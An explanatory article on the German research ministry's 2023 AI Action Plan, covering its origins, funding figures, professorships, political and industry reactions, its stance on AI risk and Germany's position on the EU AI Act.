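# The German research ministry's 2023 AI Action Plan

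## From the 2018 AI Strategy to a plan for the time after ChatGPT

The AI Action Plan (*KI-Aktionsplan*) is a programme of the German Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) for promoting artificial intelligence. The ministry published it in full on 7 November 2023, about a year after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. The plan runs to some thirty pages and divides the ministry's AI work into eleven fields of action, with 50 measures under way and at least 20 more to come. It also promises more than €1.6 billion for AI in the legislative period that began in 2021 and points to 150 additional professorships. The minister responsible was Bettina Stark-Watzinger of the liberal Free Democratic Party (FDP).

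Germany's sixteen states, the Länder, run the schools and most of the universities, so the federal ministry works mainly by funding research institutes, project grants and joint programmes with the Länder. Its oldest commitment in AI is the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), which is more than 35 years old and is now one of six publicly funded AI competence centres. Four younger AI service centres give researchers and companies computing power and advice. In 2025 the ministry became the Federal Ministry for Research, Technology and Space (BMFTR).

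Stark-Watzinger belonged to the cabinet of Chancellor Olaf Scholz, whose coalition of Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and FDP was formed in December 2021. In their coalition agreement, the three parties promised to strengthen investment in AI "measurably", and members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, later asked the government what it meant by the word. The coalition had inherited an AI policy from the previous government, with a budget that ran to 2025.

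### The AI Strategy of 2018 and its update

Angela Merkel's cabinet adopted the AI Strategy on 15 November 2018. The BMBF, the economics ministry and the labour ministry had written it together. The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) has twelve fields of action, from basic research to the labour market and the legal framework. The government intended to spend around €3 billion on them by the end of 2025, and expected contributions from business, science and the Länder to at least double that sum. It also wanted at least 100 additional AI professorships and a national network of at least twelve research centres and application hubs.

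In June 2020, Merkel's coalition agreed on a pandemic stimulus package that added €2 billion for AI, raising the planned total from €3 billion to €5 billion by 2025. That December, after seven expert forums, the government revised the AI Strategy and regrouped it under five headings: people, research, transfer and application, regulatory framework, and society (Bundesregierung 2020). New initiatives were to focus on fighting the pandemic, sustainability, and European and international networks. One reason for the revision was slow uptake. Only about six per cent of surveyed companies used AI, and companies that looked for AI staff in 2019 failed to fill 43 per cent of the posts.

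The government provided €3.5 billion of the planned €5 billion. According to the Bundesregierung (2024), €500 million in additional funds came from each of the 2019, 2020 and 2021 federal budgets, and €2 billion came from the stimulus package. By March 2024 ministries had spent about €1.97 billion of this and committed a further €1.04 billion. The BMBF received the largest share of the dedicated AI money, a little over a third, which partly explains why it felt entitled to move first in 2023.

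### How the plan arose in 2023

After ChatGPT appeared, the government at first worked on the AI Strategy as a whole. Department heads from the ministries met about it on 20 April 2023, and the three lead ministries held five workshops on 10, 17 and 19 July. The BMBF also ran its own consultation, which began on 14 June with the annual conference of the Plattform Lernende Systeme, an expert network on AI. Meetings with experts and interested parties followed on 20 June, 21 September and 18 October, with a separate discussion of AI in education on 4 July. Ministry leaders also toured the AI competence centres.

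Stark-Watzinger presented the plan on 23 August, but the ministry released only a short summary, and the opposition Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) asked why. In its written reply, *Veröffentlichung, Umsetzung und Einordnung des Künstliche Intelligenz Aktionsplans* (2023), the federal government (Bundesregierung) said it had wanted to discuss its ideas with stakeholders early. The dates partly support this, since two of the expert meetings took place after the summary came out. But the ministry had also published two of the new funding guidelines by mid-September, so the autumn talks can hardly have shaped those measures, though they could still shape the text of the plan.

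A week after the presentation, the cabinet met at Schloss Meseberg, a country house near Berlin, to look for ways out of Germany's economic weakness. The ministers also discussed the AI Action Plan, according to the trade-press article *Education and research minister unveils AI Action Plan*. The full text followed on 7 November.

### An advance contribution

On the day of publication, the SPD's parliamentary group issued a press release titled *Die deutsche Antwort auf ChatGPT* ("The German answer to ChatGPT"; SPD-Fraktion, 2023). The BMBF itself claimed much less for the plan. Stark-Watzinger writes in the preface that it is not a new AI strategy and that it sets new emphases only within the ministry's own remit. Mario Brandenburg, a parliamentary state secretary (a junior minister) at the BMBF, repeated the point to the research committee on 29 November. According to the verbatim record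 of that meeting, the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 61. Sitzung* (2023), he described the plan as a way to close gaps that the ministry could close quickly by itself.

The BMBF called the plan a *Vorleistung*, an advance contribution made in the hope that others will follow. The other ministries, business and civil society were then to join it in further developing the government's whole AI Strategy. Stark-Watzinger justified going ahead alone by arguing that generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, was moving too fast for the usual cycles of government strategy. The ministry also described the plan as a "learning strategy" that it would keep revising.

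There is little sign that the invitation worked in the first months. In March 2024 the CDU/CSU asked whether the ministries for labour, economic affairs and digital affairs would present their own AI plans. The federal government gave one answer for all three and made no commitments for any of them. It said that the lead ministries were implementing the AI Strategy together and adjusting it where necessary, and that the OECD was preparing a review of German AI with recommendations. When asked for a timetable for developing the strategy further, it referred to an earlier written answer.

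Outside Germany, the distinction between a ministry's plan and a national strategy has largely disappeared. The OECD.AI Policy Navigator, a database of government initiatives, lists the entry *AI Action Plan* (2026) under "National AI strategy".

### What the ministry made of ChatGPT

The plan's first chapter is titled "AI policy after the 'ChatGPT moment'". The BMBF calls the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 a milestone in the development of AI because of its public uptake. A million people registered within five days. In the ministry's view, a broad public knowingly tried out AI for the first time, having previously used it without noticing, for instance in web search. ChatGPT was easy to use, suited many purposes and was clearly labelled as an AI system.

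The BMBF was much less enthusiastic about the technology. It granted that ChatGPT was unusually well suited to everyday use but added that, from a research point of view, considerably more capable results were already available. Its examples of powerful AI since the turn of the millennium were the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo, though Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and each program could only play its own game. The ministry also described ChatGPT as a system for "specific purposes", a few pages after praising its wide range of uses. It seems to have underrated how new it was for a single model to take on so many different tasks.

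The ministry argues that ChatGPT became the reference point of the debate because people could experience its practical benefit and because it showed how research could lead to revenue. In the ministry's view, comparable systems from Germany and Europe often went unnoticed and too rarely led to concrete uses or earnings. The commercial exceptions it names are the software company Celonis, the translation service DeepL and Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg developer of language models. The ministry also reports that only 15 per cent of German companies used AI, and that private investment in AI in 2022 came to $2.35 billion in Germany, against $47.36 billion in the United States. Germany was stronger in research, regularly ranking among the top five or six nations for AI publications and citations.

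The BMBF calls Aleph Alpha's language model Luminous and the image generator Stable Diffusion competitive, and cites as support a magazine interview with Björn Ommer, one of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion. The interview's headline is a call for more computing power. The plan contains no test results comparing either system with its American rivals. Stanford University's *AI Index*, which the BMBF also cites, lists two German systems among the 36 most significant machine-learning systems of 2022.

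In the infrastructure chapter, the ministry gives a second explanation, which does not fit well with the first. It attributes industry's lead in generative models to better access to skilled people, data and computing power. If that is right, there was no German ChatGPT at least as much because of a lack of resources as because of a lack of attention, and better transfer from laboratory to market would close only part of the gap. The plan contains measures for both problems, but the BMBF does not say which it thinks matters more.

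The ministry concluded from this diagnosis that the state should treat access to AI tools, skills and infrastructure as part of *Daseinsvorsorge*, the German term for basic public services, as it already does with fast internet. It saw little to gain from copying the American or Chinese path and looked for openings where German industry was already strong: AI in networked factories, products for business customers, and open-source software.

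### Statistical methods, "genuine" AI and hybrid systems

The BMBF writes twice in the plan that generative systems rely heavily on statistical methods and do not use "genuine" AI methods (*genuine KI-Methoden*). Its reserved view of the technology rests on this distinction. According to the ministry, adding well-understood "genuine" methods would open up considerable potential that has not yet been exhausted.

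A language model starts with a very large number of adjustable values. In training, a program has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes rules of grammar or facts about the world into the model, so any it has learned are stored in the values.

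The ministry does not define "genuine" methods. The most likely reading comes from the 2018 AI Strategy, whose definition of AI starts with two older families of programs. Deduction systems derive statements from logical expressions and can prove, for example, that a piece of software is correct. Knowledge-based systems, formerly known as expert systems, store specialists' knowledge in explicit form. For example, if such a system contains the rule that no patient with a penicillin allergy may receive amoxicillin, it can conclude from an allergic patient's record that this patient may not have the drug, and a doctor can check every step.

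The plan also does not define hybrid AI, which the BMBF wanted to make a focus of German research. Researchers generally use the term for systems that combine learned models with explicit knowledge or logic. For instance, a language model might translate a question into a formal query, which a database or a logic program then answers exactly. Or the model might propose the steps of a proof, which a rule-based checker accepts or rejects. The weaknesses that the ministry lists for large models explain the appeal of this approach. Large models invent facts, reproduce biases, and handle mathematics, logic, sequences in time and causality poorly. They also need a great deal of data and energy, and nobody knows exactly what they have learned.

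The contrast was doubtful from the beginning as an account of what counts as AI, since the 2018 definition, which the BMBF helped to write, includes machine learning on the same footing as deduction and expert systems. The contrast was also a poor guide to where progress would come from. By late 2026, large models that still learn statistically were proving open conjectures in mathematics, the first item on the ministry's list of things such models did not understand. Most of the improvement came from more computation, training that rewards a model for correct results, and letting models reason at length before they answer, and little of it came from hand-written rules inside the models.

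The research advice that the BMBF drew from the contrast has held up better. Current systems run program code, query databases and use calculators, and in mathematics they often pass their proofs to a checker that follows fixed logical rules. Such combinations are hybrid in the usual sense and come close to the "extension" of statistical methods that the ministry had in mind. AlphaGo, one of the ministry's two examples, already worked this way in 2016, with neural networks suggesting promising moves and a search procedure working through the consequences. Invented facts and high energy use are still problems. Hybrid AI was therefore reasonable to fund, but the idea that the statistical part was not real AI gave a poor picture of how far that part could go.

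### Eleven fields of action

The BMBF groups the eleven fields under three headings and describes, for each field, where Germany stands, what it wants to achieve and what the ministry contributes. The examples in the table come from the plan and from *Artificial Intelligence*, the BMBF's online English overview of the measures.

| Heading | Field of action | One typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Research base | €61 million a year for the six AI competence centres |
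| Infrastructure | Research agenda for new approaches | Research network on "neurobiologically inspired AI" |
| Infrastructure | AI infrastructure | Computing power for AI through the AI service centres |
| Infrastructure | AI skills | Junior research groups under the leadership of women |
| Application and transfer | Transfer into growth | KI4KMU, grants for AI projects of small and medium-sized companies |
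| Application and transfer | Health | 14 projects on AI assistance for hospital processes |
| Application and transfer | Benefits for society and science | Projects that use AI in biodiversity research |
| Application and transfer | Education | "AI in higher education", a joint programme with the Länder that has funded 81 universities |
| Conditions for success | European and international cooperation | High-level European workshop for AI researchers |
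| Conditions for success | Public dialogue and multidisciplinary research | International symposium on AI in digital democracy |
| Conditions for success | Innovation-friendly regulation | Expert support for the German roadmap on AI standards |

The new measures are hard to count because the plan's lists of contributions mix existing programmes with new ones, and some measures appear twice. For example, the network on neurobiologically inspired AI is listed under both the research agenda and health, and the planned eHealth programme for young scientists under both skills and health. The ministry refers readers to its website for an overview of the initiatives. When the plan came out, the ministry had set neither a budget nor a starting date for several of the new measures. The federal government confirmed this in November 2023 for both the network and the eHealth programme.

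### The measures for generative AI

Generative AI prompted the plan, but few of the measures deal with it directly, and the BMBF gives each of those only a line or two. The furthest along was a new funding line for "flexible, resilient and efficient machine-learning models". The ministry had published its guideline in the Federal Gazette on 7 September 2023, two months before the full plan. Explaining the funding line's purpose to the Bundestag research committee, Brandenburg said that earlier funding had dealt with classical AI, such as recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users, and had left out the resilience and robustness of generative models. A robust model keeps giving usable answers when its input contains errors or differs from its training data, while an efficient one needs less data, computation or energy.

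The line supports research projects on the properties of models. This falls well short of the goal in the same chapter of the plan, where the BMBF wants Germany to become one of the leading players in large generative models, especially multimodal ones, which handle text together with images or sound. Better methods would help with that goal, but none of the four measures for generative AI described here is a commitment to build a large general-purpose model.

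The BMBF wanted Germany's big research centres to develop foundation models for research on earth, environment, energy and climate, with the option of bringing in European partners. Foundation models are large models that learn from broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. The choice of subjects is sensible because public institutes run the satellites, measuring stations and climate simulations that produce much of the data, so they do not start far behind technology companies the way they would with a general chatbot. The plan leaves open how large the models should be and who would use them.

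The BMBF announced a test environment for IT security in which researchers can evaluate generative AI. The aim was to identify the technology's opportunities and risks and quickly adjust research priorities in response. The plan does not specify which systems the researchers would examine or by what criteria.

The last of these measures was for the ministry's own offices, where, according to the Bundesregierung, the BMBF wanted to try out an automatic document summariser and a chatbot that staff could use to search internal files by asking questions. Such chatbots usually first run a search for passages that match the question, then use a language model to write an answer from them. This makes it easier to trace a statement to its source than with a chatbot that answers from training alone.

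In the plan, the BMBF said it intended to start the internal pilot before the end of 2023 and to use AI externally by the summer of 2024. The ministry was less definite in its reply to the CDU/CSU, which it sent to the Bundestag on 6 November, one day before it published the plan. There it described a public chatbot on its website as "conceivable in principle", and only if the internal trial went well.

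## The €1.6 billion, the 150 professorships and the reactions

The BMBF explained little about the €1.6 billion it had promised for AI. The plan gives separate figures for only a few measures. Its main financial information is a short table of the ministry's AI budget since 2017, reproduced here with a column comparing each year with the first.

| Year | AI budget (€ million) | Kind of figure | Multiple of 2017 |
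|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 17.4 | actual | 1.0 |
| 2018 | 20.5 | actual | 1.2 |
| 2019 | 41.9 | actual | 2.4 |
| 2020 | 85.7 | actual | 4.9 |
| 2021 | 120.2 | actual | 6.9 |
| 2022 | 280.4 | actual | 16.1 |
| 2023 | 427.2 | planned | 24.6 |
| 2024 | 483.3 | planned | 27.8 |

### What the €1.6 billion consisted of

The figures for 2022, 2023 and 2024 add up to €1,190.9 million, so about €409 million of the promised €1.6 billion had to come from elsewhere. Adding all of 2021 would still leave a gap of about €289 million, and the new government only took office that December. The CDU/CSU had noticed the difference in the August summary and asked why the ministry was announcing €1.6 billion when the measures came to just under €1.2 billion and nobody could say anything about the time after 2024.

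The federal government answered that the total included what the BMBF had already paid out since the start of the legislative period and what it had committed to specific AI measures. It also included the spending and commitments that the ministry had provisionally entered in the draft 2024 budget. All of this depended on the money being available, and the government could not yet give any details for 2025.

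The word "commitments" probably explains most of the gap. A German budget allows a ministry to spend a certain amount in the current year and, separately, to sign contracts that it will pay for in later years. For example, if the BMBF approves a three-year project worth €3 million in 2024, it might pay €1 million that year and commit to paying the other €2 million later. The table covers only the yearly budgets, while the €1.6 billion also includes such later payments. The government did not say when they would fall due, so some may have been planned for after the legislative period. A 2025 budget somewhat smaller than the one planned for 2024 would also have closed the gap, so the total was not implausible, but there was no 2025 budget yet.

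Much of the money was also not new. The budgets for 2022 and 2023 account for €707.6 million, or 44 per cent of the €1.6 billion, and 2023 was almost over when the full plan came out. For 2024, the ministry's budget contained €232.8 million from the 2020 stimulus package, nearly half of the AI budget planned for the year.

The draft budget soon became uncertain. On 15 November 2023, eight days after the BMBF published the plan, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the government's second supplementary budget for 2021, which upset the government's financial planning. The research committee was due to discuss the consequences for education and research on 29 November but postponed the item, according to the Bundestag record. In June 2026, the OECD database entry *AI Action Plan* still listed the €1.6 billion as a commitment, without the government's reservations.

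### The change in counting

The budget table combines two ways of counting. Up to 2022, the BMBF's reports on its AI funding covered only its share of the €3.5 billion in extra funds for the AI Strategy. For the plan, the ministry also counted projects that draw on other funds but have a clear link to AI. For example, the earlier reports would have left out a cancer research project that uses machine learning and draws on the ordinary health research budget, but the ministry could now count it.

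When the CDU/CSU asked whether a September 2023 list of AI funds contained mistakes, the German government conceded that the figures for 2022 are only partly comparable with those from 2023 onwards. The table in the action plan does not include this warning.

The wider definition affects the BMBF's claim that its yearly AI budget had grown more than twentyfold since 2017. The claim is arithmetically correct, since the planned 2023 budget was 24.6 times the 2017 figure. But the latest available figure under the old definition is for 2022, when the budget was 16.1 times that of 2017. A twentyfold increase required a budget of €348 million, €67.6 million more than in 2022, and the 2023 budget rose by €146.8 million. The claim therefore holds under the old definition only if at least about 46% of that rise was real growth. The government did not say how much came from real growth and how much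 from the wider definition.

The 2017 starting figure of €17.4 million was also very low. The BMBF had been supporting AI research for decades by then, and this sum can hardly have covered all of it. The government explained that the 2017 to 2021 figures are based on items it could clearly separate from other topics, such as the core funding of the competence centres, and on areas that later received extra AI money. If the ministry had applied the wider definition to every year, the increase since 2017 would probably be smaller.

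Spending still rose steeply, more than doubling between 2021 and 2022, before the definition changed. Stark-Watzinger's ministry can take only part of the credit, because the extra funds resulted largely from decisions by the previous government.

There may be no fully satisfactory way to count AI spending. Earlier in the legislative period, the federal government had told the Left party that it could not clearly separate AI projects from others, because so many research projects use AI in some way. The government gave almost the same explanation in the following legislative period. This difficulty is a reasonable excuse for an imprecise total, but it also makes the total a poor basis for claims about growth.

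Some press reports made the increase sound larger and newer than it was. The Decoder's *Germany to invest more than €1.6 billion in AI in coming years* reported that Germany would double public research funding for AI to nearly €1 billion over the next two years. The closest figure in the ministry's table is €910.5 million for 2023 and 2024 combined, compared with €400.6 million for 2021 and 2022. That is 2.3 times as much, but the increase includes the effect of the new definition. The first of the two years, 2023, was also already in its eighth month, and the planned increase from 2023 to 2024 was 13 per cent.

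According to The Decoder, the extra money would bring Germany closer to China and the United States. The US government invested about $3.3 billion in AI in 2022, according to the same article. The BMBF's planned AI budget for 2024 was less than a fifth of that, though other German ministries also funded AI.

### The 150 professorships

The BMBF's August summary listed 150 additional AI professorships under the heading *Neuerungen* ("new features"). Many readers took this to mean that the ministry would create them. The CDU/CSU asked which part of the budget would pay for the posts, where they would be and when they would be in place. The Decoder wrote of 150 new university labs.

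The 150 professorships already existed. The federal government told the CDU/CSU that universities had created all of them in the preceding years with the BMBF's support, starting with the AI Strategy. In the full plan, the BMBF then listed them among the existing resources it wanted to use and strengthen. It named 48 universities and included a map of the posts, with 27 at the largest location and one each at many others.

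On 29 November, Brandenburg gave the research committee a slightly different account. He said the plan supplemented the AI Strategy in some places, for example in that the 100 professorships originally announced had become 150. The three versions are compatible if 150 is read as the total already reached. Germany had exceeded the AI Strategy's target, which was a success, but the plan did not add another 150 posts.

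The professorships came from several programmes, and for most of these AI was only one subject among many. The government could therefore give costs for just two groups:

| | Humboldt professorships for AI | AI posts in the tenure-track programme |
|---|---|---|
| BMBF spending in 2019 | €0.12 million | €0.29 million |
| BMBF spending in 2021 | €4.12 million | €5.30 million |
| BMBF spending in 2023 (forecast) | €12.47 million | €9.49 million |
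| Average cost per post and year | about €0.71 million | about €0.12 million |

The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation awards its professorships to leading researchers from abroad, and the money can also pay for staff and equipment. Tenure-track posts offer early-career researchers a route to a permanent professorship and cost the ministry about a sixth as much. Dividing the 2023 forecasts by the average costs suggests roughly 18 Humboldt professors and 80 tenure-track posts. The remaining 50 or so would then have come from the competence centres, the Excellence Strategy for top universities, programmes of the German Research Foundation (DFG), and joint appointments between universities and research institutes.

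The two groups cost the BMBF about €22 million in 2023, around five per cent of its AI budget. With this funding, the ministry had helped to fill many university posts across the country. Brandenburg said the purpose was to ensure that young people who want to study AI can do so wherever they are. The plan sets no target for further professorships.

### What the industry associations wanted

The KI Bundesverband, an association of about 400 German AI companies, responded much more favourably in August than in November. On the day of the presentation, it welcomed the plan, especially the promise to expand computing power for AI and open it to start-ups and smaller companies (KI Bundesverband, 2023). The association had campaigned for this through its initiative LEAM (Large European AI Models), which also produced a feasibility study for the economics ministry.

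The association already had doubts about the money. It thought Germany had enough good strategy papers but implemented too little. By May 2023, the federal government had spent only €1.28 billion of the €5 billion once planned for the AI Strategy, and the draft budget for 2024 contained clear cuts to AI spending across the ministries. The association also wanted the ministries to pool their funds for a few large projects with international appeal instead of spreading them thinly over many small measures.

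On 8 November, a day after the full plan came out, the KI Bundesverband (2023) praised its clear structure and its survey of the situation. But after ten weeks it had expected a detailed breakdown of the AI budget, and it found only the table of yearly totals. Without a breakdown, it suspected the BMBF of counting projects whose main connection with AI was at best unclear.

The wider definition that the government had just confirmed gave the suspicion some basis. In its questions to the government, the CDU/CSU asked which AI projects each of 26 lines in the ministry's budget paid for. These lines range from student exchanges to climate research and fundamental physics. Projects in all these fields may well use AI, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether AI is their main purpose. The government replied that it had included the measures and projects assigned to the plan, which does not explain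 how the ministry decided what to assign.

The association was most disappointed by the plan's approach to computing power. It complained that the plan contained no firm funding for AI infrastructure and relied on expanding the existing supercomputing centres. It had hoped for large data centres built specifically for AI and open to business. It also objected that the plan did not fix the process of applying for time on public supercomputers, which AI developers found a bottleneck.

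The complaint about funding was only partly fair. According to the Bundesregierung, a joint project of the BMBF and three Länder already financed the supercomputers in Jülich, Munich and Stuttgart from 2017 to 2027, so the ministry did not need to approve new money in 2024. The BMBF also wanted to help bring a European supercomputer for industry to Germany, in addition to the existing centres, but it named no sum or date. The association had a point about dedicated AI data centres. The BMBF itself mentions that LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets for AI, has called for data centres with at least 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train large models. None of the ministry's own measures has a comparable target.

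Brandenburg answered in committee that Germany had computing capacity but did not always distribute it well. The ministry wanted to let start-ups test and run early models on public machines, as far as EU rules on state aid allowed. This would have helped a young company with a first model, but would not have given Germany the capacity to train models on the scale of the largest American companies.

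Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, welcomed the plan in August but called the transfer of knowledge from research to business perhaps Germany's greatest weakness (Bitkom, 2023). In its telephone survey of 605 companies with at least 20 employees, 24 per cent placed Germany among the world leaders in AI research, but only 2 per cent considered it the leading AI nation overall. Bitkom blamed poor implementation of the 2018 strategy, particularly restrictive rules on using even non-sensitive data.

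The BMBF largely shared this diagnosis and took its 15 per cent figure for companies using AI from Bitkom. Its response included advice and grants for smaller companies and a planned law to make research data easier to find and use. It wanted a "substantial" increase in the share of companies using AI but set no figure for it, although it set measurable targets elsewhere, such as doubling the number of AI patents and overtaking Britain in AI publications.

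In June 2024, Bitkom registered the plan as one of its lobbying topics, and the entry remained active until December 2025. The Lobbyregister entry, *KI-Anwenderfreundliche Ausgestaltung des KI-Aktionsplans des BMBF* (2024), repeats almost unchanged Bitkom's August 2023 demand to spread AI across the whole economy.

### Researchers and the research committee

Few researchers seem to have commented in public on the plan as a whole, though several had close contact with the ministry. Thomas Lippert of the Jülich supercomputing centre took part in the presentation. For a European workshop in January 2024, Brandenburg relied on Lippert, Björn Ommer and the machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf, among others. The willingness of leading scientists to work with the ministry is little evidence of what they thought of the plan. Many of the people best placed to judge it also worked at institutes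 that the ministry funds.

The sharpest public criticism came from the Bundestag and the trade press. When the Bundestag research committee discussed the plan on 29 November, Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU called it "hot air" and described the government's series of action plans as a simulation of government work. He read out a headline from Research.Table, a research policy news service, which called the plan a list of old projects and added in a subheading that the BMBF could not explain what was new and real about it.

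The accusation is mostly accurate, since the professorships, most of the measures and much of the money were old. It goes too far if it means that nothing was new, because the new guidelines for generative AI research and for research groups led by women had already been published. Jarzombek acknowledged the generative AI measure but said that the committee should talk about that and not exaggerate the rest.

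Jarzombek also called for computing centres for start-ups and medium-sized companies, less restrictive data protection, and government purchases of AI products from young firms. He named the state of Baden-Württemberg as a model, which was working with Aleph Alpha on an AI assistant called F13. He praised the retail company Schwarz Gruppe for investing €2 billion in AI in Heilbronn, and noted that the federal government had nothing to do with it. Brandenburg agreed that government should be an important customer. He had visited the Schwarz Gruppe a few days earlier and saw the ministry's contribution there mainly as training enough skilled people.

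Anna Christmann of the Greens turned the phrase "hot air" against the CDU/CSU. The previous government had promised €5 billion for AI but had never really made it available, she said, and only a little over €1 billion had been paid out. She was right that the full €5 billion never materialised, but her account was incomplete. By October 2023, the ministries had spent €1.57 billion of the €3.5 billion budgeted and had committed another €1.25 billion. The money was meant to last until 2025, and her own coalition had been in charge of spending it for almost two years. Christmann saw the plan as a useful step from general strategy to concrete action, and urged the ministry not to neglect basic research in favour of transfer.

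Holger Mann of the SPD defended the plan as a good inventory and a sensible next step. He said the coalition had multiplied the available funds in the first half of the legislative period, which in his view proved that AI was a priority. The table shows an increase from €120.2 million in 2021 to a planned €427.2 million in 2023, but an unknown part of this came from the new definition. On publication day, the SPD parliamentary group had also praised the BMBF for backing its goals with concrete measures. The KI Bundesverband complained a day later that concrete measures were often missing. Both claims had some basis, since the existing programmes were quite specific but several of the new ones had no budget or starting date.

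Stephan Seiter of the FDP, the minister's own party, liked that the plan covered everything from basic research to application. He reported that small companies and start-ups had trouble getting computing power, and asked whether the ministry was talking to private investors. Brandenburg confirmed that it was, mainly about infrastructure and possibly an AI model for education. He gave the shortage of public money as one reason, and argued that a system built with private partners was more likely to find users than one the state developed alone.

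Marc Jongen of the AfD repeated the KI Bundesverband's criticism that the ministries had no common answer to the rapid development of AI. Without one, he said, the plan would remain piecemeal. He also asked how the government would reach its goals when the 2024 draft budget reduced AI funding at other ministries. Brandenburg declined to comment on the other ministries' cuts and said the BMBF could achieve something without extra money by managing computing power better and opening up research data.

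Jongen also feared that students would lose basic academic skills if they left too much of their work to chatbots. Brandenburg replied that the ministry was strengthening education research and had increased its funding. Three weeks earlier, however, the federal government had written that it planned no new grants in 2024 for research on AI in education. Both statements can be true if the increase went to existing projects or other topics.

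Petra Sitte of the Left worried that other scientists would find it hard to check research done with AI. Brandenburg pointed to the ministry's funding for explainable AI, meaning methods that let people see how a system reached its result. He mentioned Aleph Alpha's software, which highlights the passages of text behind an answer. Sitte also asked how much the ministry planned to invest in AI in 2024 and 2025. Brandenburg answered several other questions in his closing statement but did not address this one.

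## The plan's position on AI risk and the EU AI Act

The BMBF discusses AI risk mainly in the last of the eleven fields of action, on regulation. The section starts from the calls for control that followed ChatGPT and cites three texts in its footnotes. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued in *Time* that a pause was not enough and that governments should shut down large training runs worldwide. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies.

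The BMBF cites these texts as signs of concern but does not discuss their arguments. In the opening chapter, it writes that the debate about risk needs a scientific and empirical basis and that extreme or doomsday scenarios must not guide policy. In her preface, Stark-Watzinger describes the views that AI is a cure-all and that it is a danger to humanity as two extreme positions that regularly attract the most attention.

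The ministry gives no reason for thinking the worst scenarios unlikely. Its wish for evidence is reasonable, but nobody can collect data on harm from systems that do not exist yet. An empirical approach would have meant testing current models for early signs of danger. The research committee barely discussed the subject on 29 November. Jarzombek mentioned in passing that people had debated whether humanity was about to be wiped out, and Seiter used "doomsday scenarios" to mean mass unemployment, which he did not expect in an ageing country.

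### What the ministry proposed on safety

The BMBF took nearer risks more seriously. Its plan mentions false news and manipulative targeting of voters, a growing number of fake scientific papers, and the power of a few technology companies. The ministry agrees that regulation is part of the answer and that public acceptance of AI will depend on regulation. Its own contribution is mostly research on explainability, robustness and data, the ethical and social effects of AI, and the overlap between AI and IT security. It also promises an "opportunity-oriented" impact assessment, a name that suggests a focus on benefits even though such a study is supposed to find out whether the effects are good or bad.

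Funding for IT security was small at first. In its November 2023 reply to the CDU/CSU, the federal government wrote that the ministry's budget line for communication systems and IT security had not yet funded any AI projects under the plan. About €2.4 million was available for new projects in 2024, half a per cent of that year's planned AI budget. Other budget lines may have funded related work.

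For the most advanced models, the plan offers little beyond this general research and the test environment for generative AI in IT security. It includes no programme to test whether models could help someone build biological weapons and no research on how to keep control of systems that pursue goals on their own. It does not propose a duty to report serious incidents or any limit on training. In the same month, Britain hosted the first AI safety summit and announced a public institute to test advanced models. The BMBF could have funded a testing institute or research on control within its remit, although a research ministry cannot impose duties on companies. Work on explainability may also help against severe risks.

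### What the ministry wanted from the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Under its risk-based approach, the rules become stricter as the possible harm to safety or fundamental rights grows. The law bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. For low-risk systems, those requirements are voluntary.

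The BMBF welcomed this approach in principle. It wanted the EU to regulate the use of AI, not research on it, and backed the European Parliament's position that the law should not cover AI for scientific research. It also asked lawmakers to respect what is technically possible and to involve scientists in writing standards and in the bodies that test and certify AI systems.

The ministry asked for feasible requirements on the grounds that a requirement nobody can meet amounts to a ban. Suppose a law lets hospitals buy diagnostic software only if it fully explains every result, and no developer knows how to build a neural network that does so. Hospitals then cannot buy diagnostic software that uses neural networks, even though the law does not explicitly ban it. The ministry concluded that technical solutions and standards had to back up the requirements for transparency, robustness, reliability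 and verifiability. It thought that too much bureaucracy could also have an effect similar to a ban.

The argument had some basis in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which required the training data of high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", a standard no large dataset meets. The adopted law requires this only "to the best extent possible". However, an effective ban is sometimes the right result. For example, a system for controlling trains should not be used if nobody can show that it is reliable. To make its case, the BMBF needed to explain which requirements were impossible to meet and why the products were safe enough without them, but the plan explains neither.

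### The three-country paper

The ministry published the plan during the trilogue, the closing negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. One of the main disputes was over foundation models, which the plan's chapter on regulation does not mention. Parliament wanted developers of these models to have duties regardless of what other companies later built with them. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the negotiators had made progress on a tiered system with stricter rules for more powerful models. In November, Germany, France and Italy turned against it under pressure from domestic AI companies. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) reported that members of Parliament walked out of a meeting over the issue.

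The three governments set out their alternative in mid-November, less than two weeks after the BMBF published its plan. Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) argues that the risks lie in how AI is applied, not in the technology itself. It rejects "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposes "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The only compulsory part of the proposal is the model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and limits. A card might give the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the intended use, and the results of bias and security tests.

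A public body could help write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. There would be no penalties at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and did not correct this, the EU could study the problem and then introduce penalties. The governments also opposed separate tiers for large and small developers. According to Euronews, they feared that customers would trust smaller European providers less if those providers faced lighter rules.

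The case for regulating applications is that the same model can write birthday poems and screen job candidates, and only the second use needs strict rules. But if all the duties apply to applications, a small company that builds recruitment software on someone else's model is responsible for faults it cannot correct, because it cannot inspect the training data or repair the model. Model cards would give the company information about the model but no way to fix it. Some dangers also come from a model's capabilities. A model that can help an amateur break into computer networks is dangerous even if its developer intended it for office work.

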